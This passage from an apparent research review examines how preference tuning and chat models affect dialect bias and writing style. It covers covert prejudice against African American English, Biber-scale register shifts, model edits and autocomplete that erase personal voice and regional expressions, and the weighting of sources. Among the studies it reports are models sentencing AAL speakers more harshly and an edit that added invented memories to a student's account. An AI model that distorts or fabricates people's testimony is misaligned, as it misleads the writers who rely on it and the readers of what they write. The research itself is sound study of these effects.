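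GPT-4 linked AAL most strongly with "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked openly about African Americans, its top adjectives included "intelligent" and "brilliant". They call the associations with AAL covert because the prompt never mentions race. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a short text by the defendant, the tested models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in AAL and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In murder cases, they chose a death sentence 27.7% of the time for AAL and 22.8% for standard English.

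Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to examine the effect of human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of overt associations rose from −0.22 to 1.05. For covert associations it went from −1.15 to −1.03, not a significant change. Feedback therefore seems to have changed the model's overt statements about a group without removing the prejudice triggered by dialect. It didn't measurably create or worsen that prejudice, although the gap between overt and covert associations grew. GPT-3.5 was also trained on example answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

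Of the 2,365 human-written pairs used by Mire and colleagues, 2,019 are the same tweets and translations that Hofmann and colleagues used in their matched test. On these largely shared texts, language models linked AAL speakers with bad traits, while reward models did not consistently score either version higher. Differences between the models may explain some of this gap, but a negative judgment about a speaker also need not lead to a low score for the text.

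Later tests suggest that the covert prejudice has persisted. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, tested ten models on housing-related judgments. All ten associated AAL and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than they did standard English, and Pidgin fared worst overall. The models applied different stereotypes to each dialect, so they were not simply reacting to anything nonstandard.

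*Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that models gave AAL tweets lower ratings for traits such as intelligence and sophistication, and that this bias grew when a model saw both dialects together. In AI feedback, a model usually sees two answers side by side, so if the same effect applies to answers, replacing human raters with a model could strengthen a preference for standard English. However, the models in the experiment rated people's traits, and they may judge the helpfulness of an answer differently.

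### Replies to ten varieties of English

Fleisig, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, studied the replies of finished chat models. They sent GPT-3.5 about 50 informal messages in each of ten varieties of English and measured what share of each variety's distinctive features the replies retained. GPT-3.5 retained 78% for Standard American English and 72% for Standard British English, but only 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English and 3% for AAL.

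GPT-3.5 could have produced the two high figures without adapting to the user. A model that always wrote Standard American English would keep most of that variety's features, and all the grammatical features that survived from British English also exist in American English. British spelling became much less common in replies to British users. For the eight other varieties, more features tended to survive where the population was larger, which suggests that the amount of training text had an effect.

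Fleisig and colleagues then had native speakers rate replies to messages in their own variety. Speakers of the other varieties rated the replies 19% worse for stereotyping, 25% worse for demeaning content and 15% worse for condescension than speakers of standard American and British English did. They also rated the replies 10% more respectful on average. AAL speakers were an exception on stereotyping and did not rate the replies worse than speakers of the standard varieties did.

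Each variety had different raters and message sources, including letters, text messages and Reddit posts, so some of the differences could reflect the raters' standards or the topics. The models are now old, and testing only finished systems can't show which training stage caused the problems.

Copying the user's dialect did not solve these problems. When GPT-3.5 was told to match the style of the message, raters scored its responses 9% worse for stereotyping and 6% worse for comprehension. They found GPT-4's imitations warmer than GPT-3.5's and better at comprehension, but also 18% more stereotyping. One Nigerian English speaker was glad that ChatGPT was almost "responding like people like me", while an AAL speaker was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of chatbots reproducing AAL.

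### AAL speakers' own ratings

If AAL speakers prefer a chatbot that uses standard English, a reward model with the same preference may represent them accurately. *Finding A Voice* (Finch, Paek and colleagues, 2025) recruited university students who had grown up around AAL and used it often. Twelve of them rated written dialogues in which a chatbot played roles such as doctor, teacher and customer assistant. Llama 3.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had rewritten the chatbot's lines in light, medium or heavy AAL.

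The students rated the standard English chatbot best on every quality, with especially large leads for trustworthiness and for suiting its role. Ratings generally fell as the amount of AAL increased. Preference tuning on these students' choices would have trained a reward model to score standard English higher.

The students may have been rejecting bad imitations. The heavy versions relied on respelled words, averaging more than three per turn, and Finch and colleagues think this made the AAL exaggerated and offensive. The chatbot was supposed to sound like a middle-aged African American woman, but evaluators said that most of the models sounded like a young man. The students also read finished conversations instead of talking to the chatbot themselves. Finch and colleagues add that people may expect technology to use standard English because it nearly always has.

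Results differed for spoken chatbots, which eight students rated. The most successful version combined an African American voice with standard English wording. It scored higher than a standard American voice on every quality, and adding a little AAL also improved ratings for warmth and similarity to the listener. These students welcomed some signs of a shared identity, though not necessarily AAL grammar in writing. With eight or twelve evaluators from one university, the study can't establish what AAL speakers in general want.

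### Applying dialect results to forms of argument

Both texts in a matched pair make the same argument, so a low score for an AAL summary of the factory evidence does not show how the reward model would score the resident's account. But a consistent penalty for AAL would affect testimony more than summaries if people who testify used AAL more often than people who write summaries.

The existing results suggest one way dialect and form of argument might interact. Many of the benchmark answers are explanations, advice or refusals, while the human-written pairs are largely social media posts, often about the writer's own life. Reward models might penalise AAL in explanatory prose but accept it in personal remarks, which would explain why the penalty appeared in all 17 models on the benchmark but not on the human-written pairs. The garbled conversions, the missing prompts and the direction of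 rewriting could explain this difference just as well.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having AAL speakers write the factory summary and the resident's account in each dialect, giving four texts for the same prompt. Suppose a reward model gave them these invented scores.

| | Standard English | AAL | Dialect penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 2.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Resident's account | 1.5 | 1.4 | 0.1 |
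| Summary's lead | 0.5 | −0.2 | |

In this example, the reward model scores the summary higher in standard English and the account higher in AAL. A researcher would therefore find a large dialect penalty by testing only summaries, but almost none by testing only accounts. If the penalty were 0.8 for both forms, the summary would score 0.5 higher than the account in both dialects, so dialect would not affect how the reward model ranks the two forms of argument.

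## The style tuned models write in, in English and other languages

A chat model's writing doesn't always match what its reward model scores highly, so researchers also have to examine the writing itself. Most have compared the writing of finished models with that of people. Some have compared a tuned model with its base model, which shows the combined effect of all the training after pretraining (post-training). Very few have separated the effect of preference tuning from that of the rest of post-training.

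### Biber's scales

Much of this work uses a method that the linguist Douglas Biber set out in *Variation across Speech and Writing* (1988). A program counts 67 features in a text, such as past-tense verbs, first-person pronouns and nominalisations, which are nouns formed from verbs or adjectives ("development", "robustness"). Biber looked for features that tended to occur together in texts from 23 registers. Past-tense verbs and third-person pronouns, for example, are both common in fiction and rare in contracts. He found six such groups of features and turned each into a scale.

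| Scale, from high to low | Some features that raise the score |
|---|---|
| Involved to informational | "I" and "you", contractions, verbs such as "think" |
| Narrative to non-narrative | Past tense, "he" and "she", present participial clauses ("leaning on his stick, he...") |
| Explicit to situation-dependent reference | Relative clauses, nominalisations, phrases joined by "and" |
| Persuasive to neutral | "Must", "should", "if" clauses |
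| Abstract to non-abstract | Passives, connectives such as "therefore" |
| Elaborated on the spot to integrated | "That" clauses, as in "I think that..." |

To score a text, researchers calculate how many standard deviations each feature's rate is above or below its average. They then add the values for features that raise the score and subtract the values for those that lower it. A rare feature can therefore change the score a lot. For example, if a feature occurs twice per 1,000 words on average, with a standard deviation of two, a text that uses it eight times per 1,000 words gains three points from that feature.

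The encyclopedic summary about the factory would fall near the informational end of the first scale. The resident's account, with its "I've" and "my boy", is more involved and more narrative, and the campaigner's "must" and "should" raise the persuasion score. But the scales measure register and reflect the form of an argument only indirectly. For example, the tannery answer would count as partly narrative because of its past-tense verbs, although it argues from precedent.

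### Base and tuned models continuing the same texts

In *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024, published in PNAS in 2025), Reinhart, Markey and colleagues used Biber's features to compare six models with human writers. They collected English texts ranging from podcasts and television scripts to academic articles. They gave each model roughly the first 500 words of a text and asked it to write 500 more in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared the result with the author's own next 500 words. Their main analysis covers 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable answer.

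GPT-4o used present participial clauses 5.3 times as often as the human authors, as in "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring". It used "that" clauses as subjects 2.6 times as often, nominalisations 2.1 times as often and phrases joined by "and" 1.9 times as often. GPT-4o Mini and the two tuned versions of Llama 3 showed the same pattern, while the base versions of Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates. Larger models did not write more like people. One type of classifier could distinguish each tuned model's text from human text with well over 90% accuracy, but its accuracy was only about 75% for the base models.

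The base and tuned versions of Llama 3 share the same pretraining, so the differences in style between them must have arisen later, though the study doesn't show at which stage. GPT-4o's differences from people could still come from its pretraining text. Reinhart and colleagues suggest that raters' preferences or the choice of training tasks, such as summarisation, might explain why tuned models differ in style from one another.

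*Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* (2024) found that base models writing news used more pronouns and fewer nouns and adjectives than journalists did. So dense, noun-heavy prose isn't simply what language models produce by nature.

These comparisons may be flawed because base and tuned models receive different prompts. A base model continues a text, while a tuned model gets an instruction in a chat format, which might bring out assistant-like prose. Anand, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* by having base and tuned models continue the same openings of essays, stories, abstracts, opinion pieces and news articles, at similar lengths. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 98.5% of the tuned models' texts and 9.2% of the base models'. When three pairs of models received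 identical raw text, the detection rate was still 31 to 90 percentage points higher for the tuned versions. But detectors respond to any difference between model and human text, so these figures don't show how much of the gap is due to formality.

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar continuation test with British texts and 16 models. Most models moved towards the informational end of the first scale and towards explicit reference on the third. Scores on the narrative scale hardly changed. The base version of Llama 3.1 matched the human authors most closely overall, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the first and second parts of the human texts.

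OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, also did well. Milička and colleagues compare it to uncontaminated steel made before nuclear testing, because newer base models may have learned from text that earlier chat models wrote. If so, comparing a recent base model with its tuned version could understate the effect of tuning, because the base model would already have picked up some of the chat style.

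The tuned style also differs from institutional prose in some ways. GPT-4o used passives with no named agent, which are common in official and academic writing, about half as often as people did. Most of the models Milička and colleagues tested also became less abstract on the scale that counts passives. GPT-4o's vocabulary is even further from an encyclopedia's. It used "camaraderie" 162 times and "tapestry" 155 times as often as the human authors, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. Reinhart and colleagues note that such words may suit some fiction but look overwritten or sentimental in other genres.

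### Separating fine-tuning from preference tuning

Some comparisons can't isolate even the effect of post-training. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) compares older base models with newer tuned ones, so any difference might come from tuning or from several years of other changes. Studies that compare versions of a model saved at each stage of training come closer to isolating the effect of post-training.

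Anand and colleagues compared training stages and found that supervised fine-tuning contributed most to the AI-like style, while DPO and later reinforcement learning added to it in some kinds of text. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) measured how much each stage narrowed OLMo-2's stories and found a less consistent order. It used the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible continuations at each point in a text.

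| OLMo-2 version | Reduction from supervised fine-tuning | Reduction from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| 13 billion parameters | 14.9% | 25.6% |

These figures isolate the contribution of preference tuning, which was substantial in both models. Nik Khah and Bahreini's finding that almost all of the change came from supervised fine-tuning may therefore not hold for larger models. But the branching factor measures variety, not register, so a model's stories could become more alike without becoming more formal.

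*Not X, but When* (2026) examined the use of one construction, the Mandarin equivalent of "not X but Y", across training stages. Commercial models offered online used it between 2.38 and 8.68 times per 10,000 characters, compared with 0.942 times in human text. The researchers also gave the same 1,061 prompts to 12 smaller, publicly available models: five base models, five taken after supervised fine-tuning and two taken after DPO. Ten of the 12 used the construction less than 0.5 times per 10,000 characters, and none used it more than 1.41 times.

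Neither stage was therefore enough to produce the habit in these public recipes, which is evidence that preference tuning doesn't always make models write this way. The evidence is limited because only two of the models had been through DPO, and the commercial models may differ from them in size, data and much else.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) argues that post-training doesn't make the AI style worse. The paper compares four base models with their tuned versions on 24 features, including headings, bullet points and phrases such as "in conclusion". For each model, it calculates how many times more often, on average, these features occur than in human text. This average didn't differ significantly between the base and tuned versions in any of the four pairs.

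This is a weak test, because a few features with enormous values dominate the averages. OLMo's average rose from about 8 times the human rate to about 105 times, and even that increase wasn't significant (p = 0.26). The average also rose in two of the other three pairs. With so much noise, the lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that tuning has no effect.

Mahapatra offers a more useful explanation for the style, which is that people mostly ask chat models to explain things, and explanations tend to be formal when humans write them too. Chat models would therefore look more formal than the web as a whole even if training had given them no preference for formality. This could explain some of the headings and lists that users notice, but it can't easily explain the results of Reinhart and colleagues or Milička and colleagues, whose models were continuing texts with an established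 genre.

### Default and requested registers

If models adapt their style to the context, a prompt with no context should reveal their default. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models reason about questions such as which of two countries has "better vibes" and then choose one. In four versions of the task, the model was writing a news article, a school essay, a Reddit post or a video blog script. The fifth, supposedly neutral version gave only the question.

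The neutral prompt produced formal, essay-like reasoning that was closer to the school essays than to the Reddit posts or video scripts, and it hedged more than any of the others. Clichés were common in both this reasoning and the news, and about half as common in the Reddit posts and video scripts. These results describe the models' reasoning before a forced choice, so their ordinary answers may differ. The researchers tested only finished models, so they can't say whether preference tuning created this default.

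The default may also depend on instructions that developers add to each conversation. Milička and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 a short request to continue a text, either alone or after the long instructions that ChatGPT used in late 2023. The longer instructions caused a large and fairly uniform change in style. The training was identical in both cases, so someone who compared ChatGPT with a base model could mistakenly attribute the effect of the instructions to tuning.

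Stronger evidence against a uniform institutional style comes from *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues, 2026). Seven tuned models wrote conversations, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news reports. Each prompt described a situation, such as the speakers and topics of a conversation, but didn't include the opening of a text.

The models' conversations were less involved than real ones, and their how-to articles tended to be less persuasive than people's. Both results fit an impersonal default. But six of the seven models wrote more narrative academic introductions than human researchers did. In creative writing, some models were less narrative than people, while others were about as narrative or more so.

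So tuned models don't simply remove narrative from whatever they write, but a higher narrative score doesn't necessarily mean more storytelling. In the academic texts, all seven models used the past tense less often than people did, but they used more present participial clauses, which also raise the score. An introduction full of phrases such as "building on this approach" could score as more narrative without telling more of a story. This may not be the whole explanation, because third-person pronouns and several other features also count toward the score.

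Nieth and colleagues didn't test base models because they tend not to follow such instructions. One of their comparisons might still point to an effect of tuning. Apertus, which learned from about 4 million instruction examples, wrote more like people than Llama 3.3, which learned from over 10 million, in every register except conversation. But the two models also differ in pretraining data and design, so the comparison is only a reason to run an experiment.

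Whether models overuse a rhetorical figure can also depend on the register. *Artificial Epanorthosis* counted emphatic corrections ("not X but Y") in texts by three Claude models. In speeches, the models used 33.5 per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 for human speakers. In informal answers to questions, they used 1.3, compared with 8.2 for people. Their rates were close to human rates in encyclopedic prose, journalism and argument. Neither large difference would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests, and the human speeches were a century or more old.

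More recent models still write densely. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* (Colando, Franke and colleagues, 2026) repeated the academic part of the continuation test with GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. The models' prose was denser than both undergraduates' reports and statisticians' published articles. That makes the density harder to defend as ordinary expert style, although the models were continuing other research papers rather than writing about the students' data. The comparison again uses finished models, so it can't isolate the effect of preference tuning. A similar shift appears when models help people with their own essays. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found half as many pronouns in those essays.

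### Czech texts and advice in 12 languages

Milička and colleagues repeated their experiment in Czech, using eight scales that linguists had developed for that language. The shifts were much larger than in English. Even the best model, Claude 3 Opus, was about as far from the human texts as the worst models were in English.

The models often shifted in the same direction. Their Czech became more cohesive, more general and more focused on one topic. It also became more factual, expressed less attitude and addressed the reader less. These changes resemble institutional style more closely than some of the English results do. On the scales for static versus dynamic and prepared versus spontaneous language, though, the models imitated the human texts fairly well.

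Preference tuning or a shortage of Czech in the training text might have caused the Czech shifts. The researchers couldn't compare Czech output before and after tuning, as they could with Llama in English, because they found no base model that worked properly in Czech.

To study a model's style in another language, researchers sometimes ask it to answer in English as a native speaker of that language. Won and Hu (2026), in *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, tested whether this works. They took 600 questions about work, friends, family and relationships from an online forum and translated them into 12 languages, including Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Persian. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, answered in each language, and Won and Hu translated the answers into English. The same models then answered the original questions in English while posing as native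 speakers.

Answers written in the other language were more formal, more concrete and more attentive to the other person's feelings than answers from the English-language personas. The personas used more words for friendship and support but offered less help with planning. They also favoured confrontation more often when the models had to choose a course of action.

One question was about a boyfriend who responds to all criticism with "I didn't mean to". GPT-5.5's Korean answer suggested saying "I hope you won't hear my feedback as an attack". When answering in English as a Korean speaker, it suggested demanding that he take responsibility. The Korean answer scored higher for formality (3 to 2 on a five-point scale) and social attunement (5 to 3).

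Models therefore change their style with the language they are writing in, and giving them a persona in English is a poor way to predict that change. But Won and Hu had no human answers for comparison, so they can't say which method is closer to how Koreans give advice. GPT-4o scored the answers after translation, which may have changed their tone. All eight models had finished training, so the effect of preference tuning remains unknown.

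### Agreement and organisation in English and Chinese

Studies of debate seem closer to the question of how models argue. For *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026), Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues collected 281 statements from the debating site Kialo and asked two American and two Chinese models, in English and in Chinese, whether they agreed with each. For example, the American models generally agreed that unpaid internships should be banned, while the Chinese models tended to disagree.

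The researchers scored the answers on Geert Hofstede's six dimensions of culture, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. The differences between the American and Chinese models followed the same trends as those between people in the two countries. Changing the language of the prompt had little effect on a model's values. However, the comparison between countries used only the statements on which the two groups of models differed, so it leaves out the many views they may have shared.

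The study provides very little evidence about form of argument, because the researchers told every model to set out arguments for and against each statement before taking a position. A model that would normally have argued from precedent or a personal story had little chance to do so. The researchers also tested only finished models, so the study can't show whether preference tuning contributed to the differences in values.

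None of these studies tests whether answers in Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Japanese or an African language follow the organisation of an English essay. The Mandarin study of "not X but Y" counts a construction within sentences. Won and Hu measured tone and practical guidance, and their languages didn't include Hindi or any from sub-Saharan Africa. Neither method would detect a model that writes idiomatic Arabic sentences but arranges them like an American student's essay.

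Researchers could test this directly by asking models and people the same questions in the same language. Readers who know that language's conventions would then mark where the main claim appears, what supports it and whether the writer addresses an opposing view. The human answers are essential because a model that writes a linear Chinese sales letter hasn't necessarily borrowed the form from English, since Zhu's Chinese sales letters were also linear.

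Chinese would be a practical language for comparing a model before and after preference tuning, because the Mandarin study got usable answers from public models saved at each stage. The lack of a working base model in Czech suggests the comparison would be much harder in languages with less training text.

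## What changes when a model edits or completes people's writing

People who ask a chat model for an edit have already chosen how to make their case, so the edit can show how the model handles testimony or advocacy that it might not have written by default. The experiments on editing and autocomplete all used fully trained models, so they can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Essays written with a model's help

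*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* describes a trial in which 100 native English speakers in the United States each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. The researchers randomly assigned 45 to write alone and gave the other 55 access to GPT-4o Mini, a small model from 2024, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 wrote most of the text themselves, some using the model only for advice or information. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

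The heavy users' essays were 68.9% more likely to stay neutral than the essays of people who wrote alone. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 unaided essays had been neutral, about 51 in 100 of the heavy users' would have been. The heavy users' essays also had half as many pronouns, cited statistics and expert opinion more often, and drew less on personal experience. All of these differences are shifts towards institutional style.

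But the participants chose how much to use the model. Someone with no strong opinion about money, or no story to tell, may be more willing to let a model do the writing. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would have avoided this problem, but the main results compare only the heavy users with the people who wrote alone.

Some heavy users also asked, at least in part, for the style of writing they got. One gave the model a balanced thesis, that money meets basic needs but can't bring true happiness by itself, and later requested a paragraph on research studies. Another asked for "an opening with an objective point of view". For both requests, the model chose the same 2010 study of income and happiness by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton.

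Light users of the model wrote essays much like the unaided ones, though they cited experts more, and they felt just as strongly that the essays were in their own voice. Heavy users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied as everyone else. A developer who collected only satisfaction ratings from these writers would miss these losses.

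### Edits to finished essays

The second experiment avoids self-selection because the researchers requested all the edits. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after receiving an expert's comments. The researchers gave the first drafts and the comments to GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a Claude Haiku model, then compared the models' revisions with the students' own.

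When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60% and increased adjectives by 57 to 90%. The students' revisions typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%. Even in edits the researchers call minimal, the models cut pronouns by 31 to 56%.

The name "minimal edits" is misleading, because the prompt for them was "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count." Asking the models to revise the essay for grammar had a much smaller effect. On one measure of change in meaning, GPT-5 Mini's grammar edits moved the essays by about 0.05, compared with at least 0.24 for its "minimal" edits. Some of the change also came from following advice. On a second measure, grammar edits by Gemini and GPT-5 Mini shifted the essays roughly three times as much when the prompt included the expert's comments, which covered claims and reasoning as well as wording.

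A grammar edit could still alter an argument. One student wrote that the perks of self-driving cars did not outweigh the cons, so perhaps America wasn't ready for them. In Claude's version, the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, but America still wasn't ready. The edit reversed the student's reason, so the conclusion no longer followed from it.

General revisions of the essays contained 37 to 54% more positive words and 24 to 38% more negative ones, so by this measure the edits did not make the essays colder. The count uses a dictionary of words with emotional associations, so the increase may partly reflect a change of vocabulary. The researchers suggest, but didn't test, that training on human feedback rewards whatever persuades most people, whether emotion or statistics, and they compare the result to clickbait. If they are right, raters may be rewarding persuasiveness in general,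 and institutional style would be only one way to achieve it.

Pronoun counts also don't capture how a model changed one student's testimony. The essay opened with a car crash that injured a roommate's friends on their way to a birthday celebration. GPT-5 Mini kept the story and the student's first-person refusal to buy a self-driving car under all five prompts the researchers tried. But in the "minimal" edit, it added that the accident "has haunted" the writer. When asked to expand the essay, it added a memory of laughing on the trip, although the student had been waiting for the friends to arrive.

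An equivalent edit to the resident's account of the factory might add a night in hospital that never happened. The account would be more vivid and still in the first person, but it would be false, which could do a witness more damage than an impersonal tone.

### Personal stories after revision

In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) had GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improve 300 personal stories, and the loss of pronouns was much smaller than in the essays. First-person pronouns fell by about 9% and contractions by 31%, while emotional words rose by 14%. The pronoun figures for stories and essays are not directly comparable, because the essay study counted all pronouns. It is also easier to remove "I" from an essay about transport policy than from a personal story.

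The models also changed how the narrators told their stories. They made phrases such as "I saw" and "I walked" less common and phrases such as "looking back" more common. They also replaced words such as "because" with abstract nouns such as "realization". These shifts were small to moderate, but they affect what a reader learns from testimony. Such an edit might turn the resident's "Sundays, when it shuts, he breathes easy" into "Looking back, I now recognise a pattern in his symptoms." The second version is still testimony, but it replaces the observation with a conclusion.

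The models made much the same changes when the prompt said "rewrite" instead of "improve", so a request for better prose doesn't fully explain the changes. The models removed many contractions from transcripts of spoken stories but added a few to written recollections that were already formal, so they didn't make every text more formal.

Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the average change by 32%. This instruction almost eliminated the loss of action and perception verbs but reduced the effect on first-person pronouns by only 10 to 15%. GPT-5.4 changed the stories least under every prompt.

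### Autocomplete for Indian and American writers

Autocomplete can influence a sentence before the writer has decided how to finish it. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) studied this with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all writing in English. Each participant wrote at least 50 words about a favourite food, public figure and festival, and also wrote an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. Just over half saw suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o, a 2024 model now several generations old.

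Suggestions cut the time per task by 35% for Indians and 30% for Americans. The difference was not significant, so the timings don't clearly support the researchers' claim that Americans gained more efficiency from the suggestions. They based this claim on writing speed divided by the number of suggestions a person accepted. Indians accepted more suggestions, which lowers their figure almost automatically, because the calculation divides a writer's whole speed and not just the gain from suggestions.

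There is better evidence that suggestions made Indian and American writing more alike. The researchers measured the similarity between numerical representations of the essays, where 1 is a perfect match. They also trained a classifier to predict which country a writer came from.

| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
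| Classifier accuracy, all tasks | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Classifier accuracy, emails only | 82.9% | 60.0% |

The emails are the most informative because they don't mention festivals or food that would reveal the writer's background. When people wrote with suggestions, the classifier did little better than always answering "Indian", which would have been right for 55% of the emails. This result comes from only 118 emails, but it suggests that the model affected how people made a request as well as what they wrote about.

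Agarwal and colleagues compared texts written with suggestions in each country with unaided texts from the other, to see which group's writing moved towards the other's. Suggestions brought Indian writing 0.22 standard deviations closer to unaided American writing, and American writing 0.12 closer to unaided Indian writing. Both effects are small, and they differ only in degree. Grammar correction probably doesn't explain the larger shift towards American style, since errors fell by similar amounts in both countries.

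Some of the lost detail was cultural. One Indian participant who wrote without suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi at Diwali and lighting earthen lamps, while another who saw suggestions wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The first festival the model suggested was always Christmas, but few people changed their topic to match. Three of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose Christmas, compared with five of the 36 who saw suggestions. None of the tasks asked participants to argue for a disputed claim, so the experiment can't show whether autocomplete changes the form of an argument.

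*Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues, 2026) repeated part of the experiment with 149 Indians and Americans, again using GPT-4o. Suggestions supplied 44% of the text for Indians and 18% for Americans. The gap was wider than in the original study, where the figures were 53% and 42%. This supports the finding that Indians rely more on suggestions, but the study can't confirm the shift towards American style because no participants wrote without suggestions.

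In the new experiment, seeing a chart of GPT-4o's answers to World Values Survey questions before writing made participants rely less on the model. Suggestions made up 24% of their text, compared with 36% for people who saw no chart, and their essays more often included specific personal details. Two other versions, in which participants first answered the survey questions themselves, had no clear effect on reliance.

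### Direct and indirect emails in Japan and the United States

A model can also spread styles other than the American one. In *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026) had 86 Japanese and 89 American employees write three emails to a boss in their own languages. Participants wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they could edit an AI-generated draft. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect, with many apologies and polite requests. The researchers counted markers of indirectness and politeness per 100 words and compared each assisted email with the unaided one.

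| Writers | Change with a direct draft | Change with an indirect draft |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese | −3.70 | +0.23 |
| American | −0.53 | +4.90 |

Japanese participants wrote more indirectly when they worked alone, and each group changed most when the draft clashed with its usual style. This follows almost directly from how much of the drafts people kept. On average, 87 to 95% of the words in the final emails came from the draft, so the change in style was roughly the difference between the writer's usual style and the draft's.

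The experiment probably overstates what happens in ordinary use. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a set of drafts, and Sakai and colleagues chose the ones that contrasted most. The models also wrote more indirectly when prompted in Japanese, so a Japanese employee would normally get a draft that fits better. And the analysis includes only people who requested both drafts, which 97% of the Japanese participants and 64% of the Americans did. Several Americans who wrote without the drafts said they wanted to sound genuine or didn't trust AI with a delicate matter.

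### Politeness in Indian, Singaporean and Nigerian English

Navneet, Chandra and Zhang (2026) also report a loss of local politeness as their main finding in *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?*. They gave five small open models 1,490 emails, social media posts and news texts in Indian, Singaporean, Nigerian and American English to edit, and checked whether 108 expressions typical of the three non-American varieties survived. The expressions include "do the needful", an Indian phrase for doing what is necessary, and the Singaporean particle "lah", which can soften or strengthen a statement.

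The overall erasure rate in the paper is 10.26%, averaged over three prompts. But when the prompt was to make a text more professional and grammatically correct, the models removed 53.1% of the expressions, by a direct count.

| Type of expression | Example | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness | "Respected sir" | 71.5% |
| Grammar | "Discuss about" | 56.3% |
| Vocabulary | "Do the needful" | 37.1% |

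The paper doesn't explain why the two figures differ so much. The average probably includes texts that contained none of these expressions, since its sample size covers the whole collection. Including those texts would lower the average, because they had none to remove. The direct count is therefore a better guide to how often an expression disappears.

When the prompt instead asked for clarity and grammar "while preserving cultural voice & regional expressions", the average erasure rate fell from 11.56% to 8.21%, a reduction of 29%. The texts stayed about as close to their original meaning. For one model, however, the researchers judged that under this prompt words such as "kindly" more often survived but lost their deference. They consulted no speakers of the varieties, so it isn't clear whether readers would notice. In a small test on 200 texts, forcing the model to copy the marked expressions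 reduced erasure more, by 47%.

Keeping these expressions didn't guarantee a faithful edit. Qwen3 removed the fewest but changed the original meaning most, while Mistral removed the most and changed it least. Navneet and colleagues attribute the differences between models to how developers aligned them, but didn't test this.

### When writers want formal English

One could reply that the models followed their instructions. Many people seek help with their writing because schools and employers reward formal standard English. An applicant to a firm in Chicago might lose an interview if a tool left "Respected sir" in the letter out of respect for Indian English. The heavy users in the essay trial were satisfied even though they knew the essays didn't sound like them, which suggests that some writers willingly give up their own voice in exchange for the help.

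The reply is plausible, but none of these experiments measured grades, job offers or readers' reactions. It is also strongest when the reader expects the model's style. Like the Finnish scientists who adapted their grant proposals to each funder, someone applying to a firm in Delhi has reason to keep "Respected sir", a formal greeting there. Some of the models' edits replaced it with "Hello", which applies one country's idea of professional writing to a letter that may be meant for another. Because "Hello" is less formal, a demand for formal English can't justify the change.

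The reply also doesn't cover changes that the writer didn't request and wouldn't want. The students had to argue for or against self-driving cars in the style of a newspaper opinion piece. After reading the expert's comments, the student with the crash story argued more firmly against the cars, while GPT-5 Mini's general revision of the same draft recommended "cautious, phased adoption". A teacher who rewards formal English could still mark that version down for failing to take a side.

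## How models weigh institutional sources and personal testimony

Chat models also have to weigh other people's claims. A search assistant may find that the health department and a resident disagree about a factory, and a model that summarises public comments has to leave some out. As with editing, the main experiments used only fully trained models, so they show whose claims a model gives more weight but not which stage of training is responsible.

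### Contradictory facts from invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested whether the name of a source is enough to change which of two contradictory facts a model accepts. They used fictional people, organisations and products, so no model could already know the answers. Changing one detail at a time, such as a date of birth, produced 7,440 pairs of equally plausible facts. A model had to choose between the two versions, shown in plain tables. The researchers then attributed the tables to invented sources: government agencies (such as the civil registry of a made-up town), local newspapers, named individuals or social media accounts.

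They measured how much the sources changed the model's answer:

source preference = P(A with sources) − P(A without sources)

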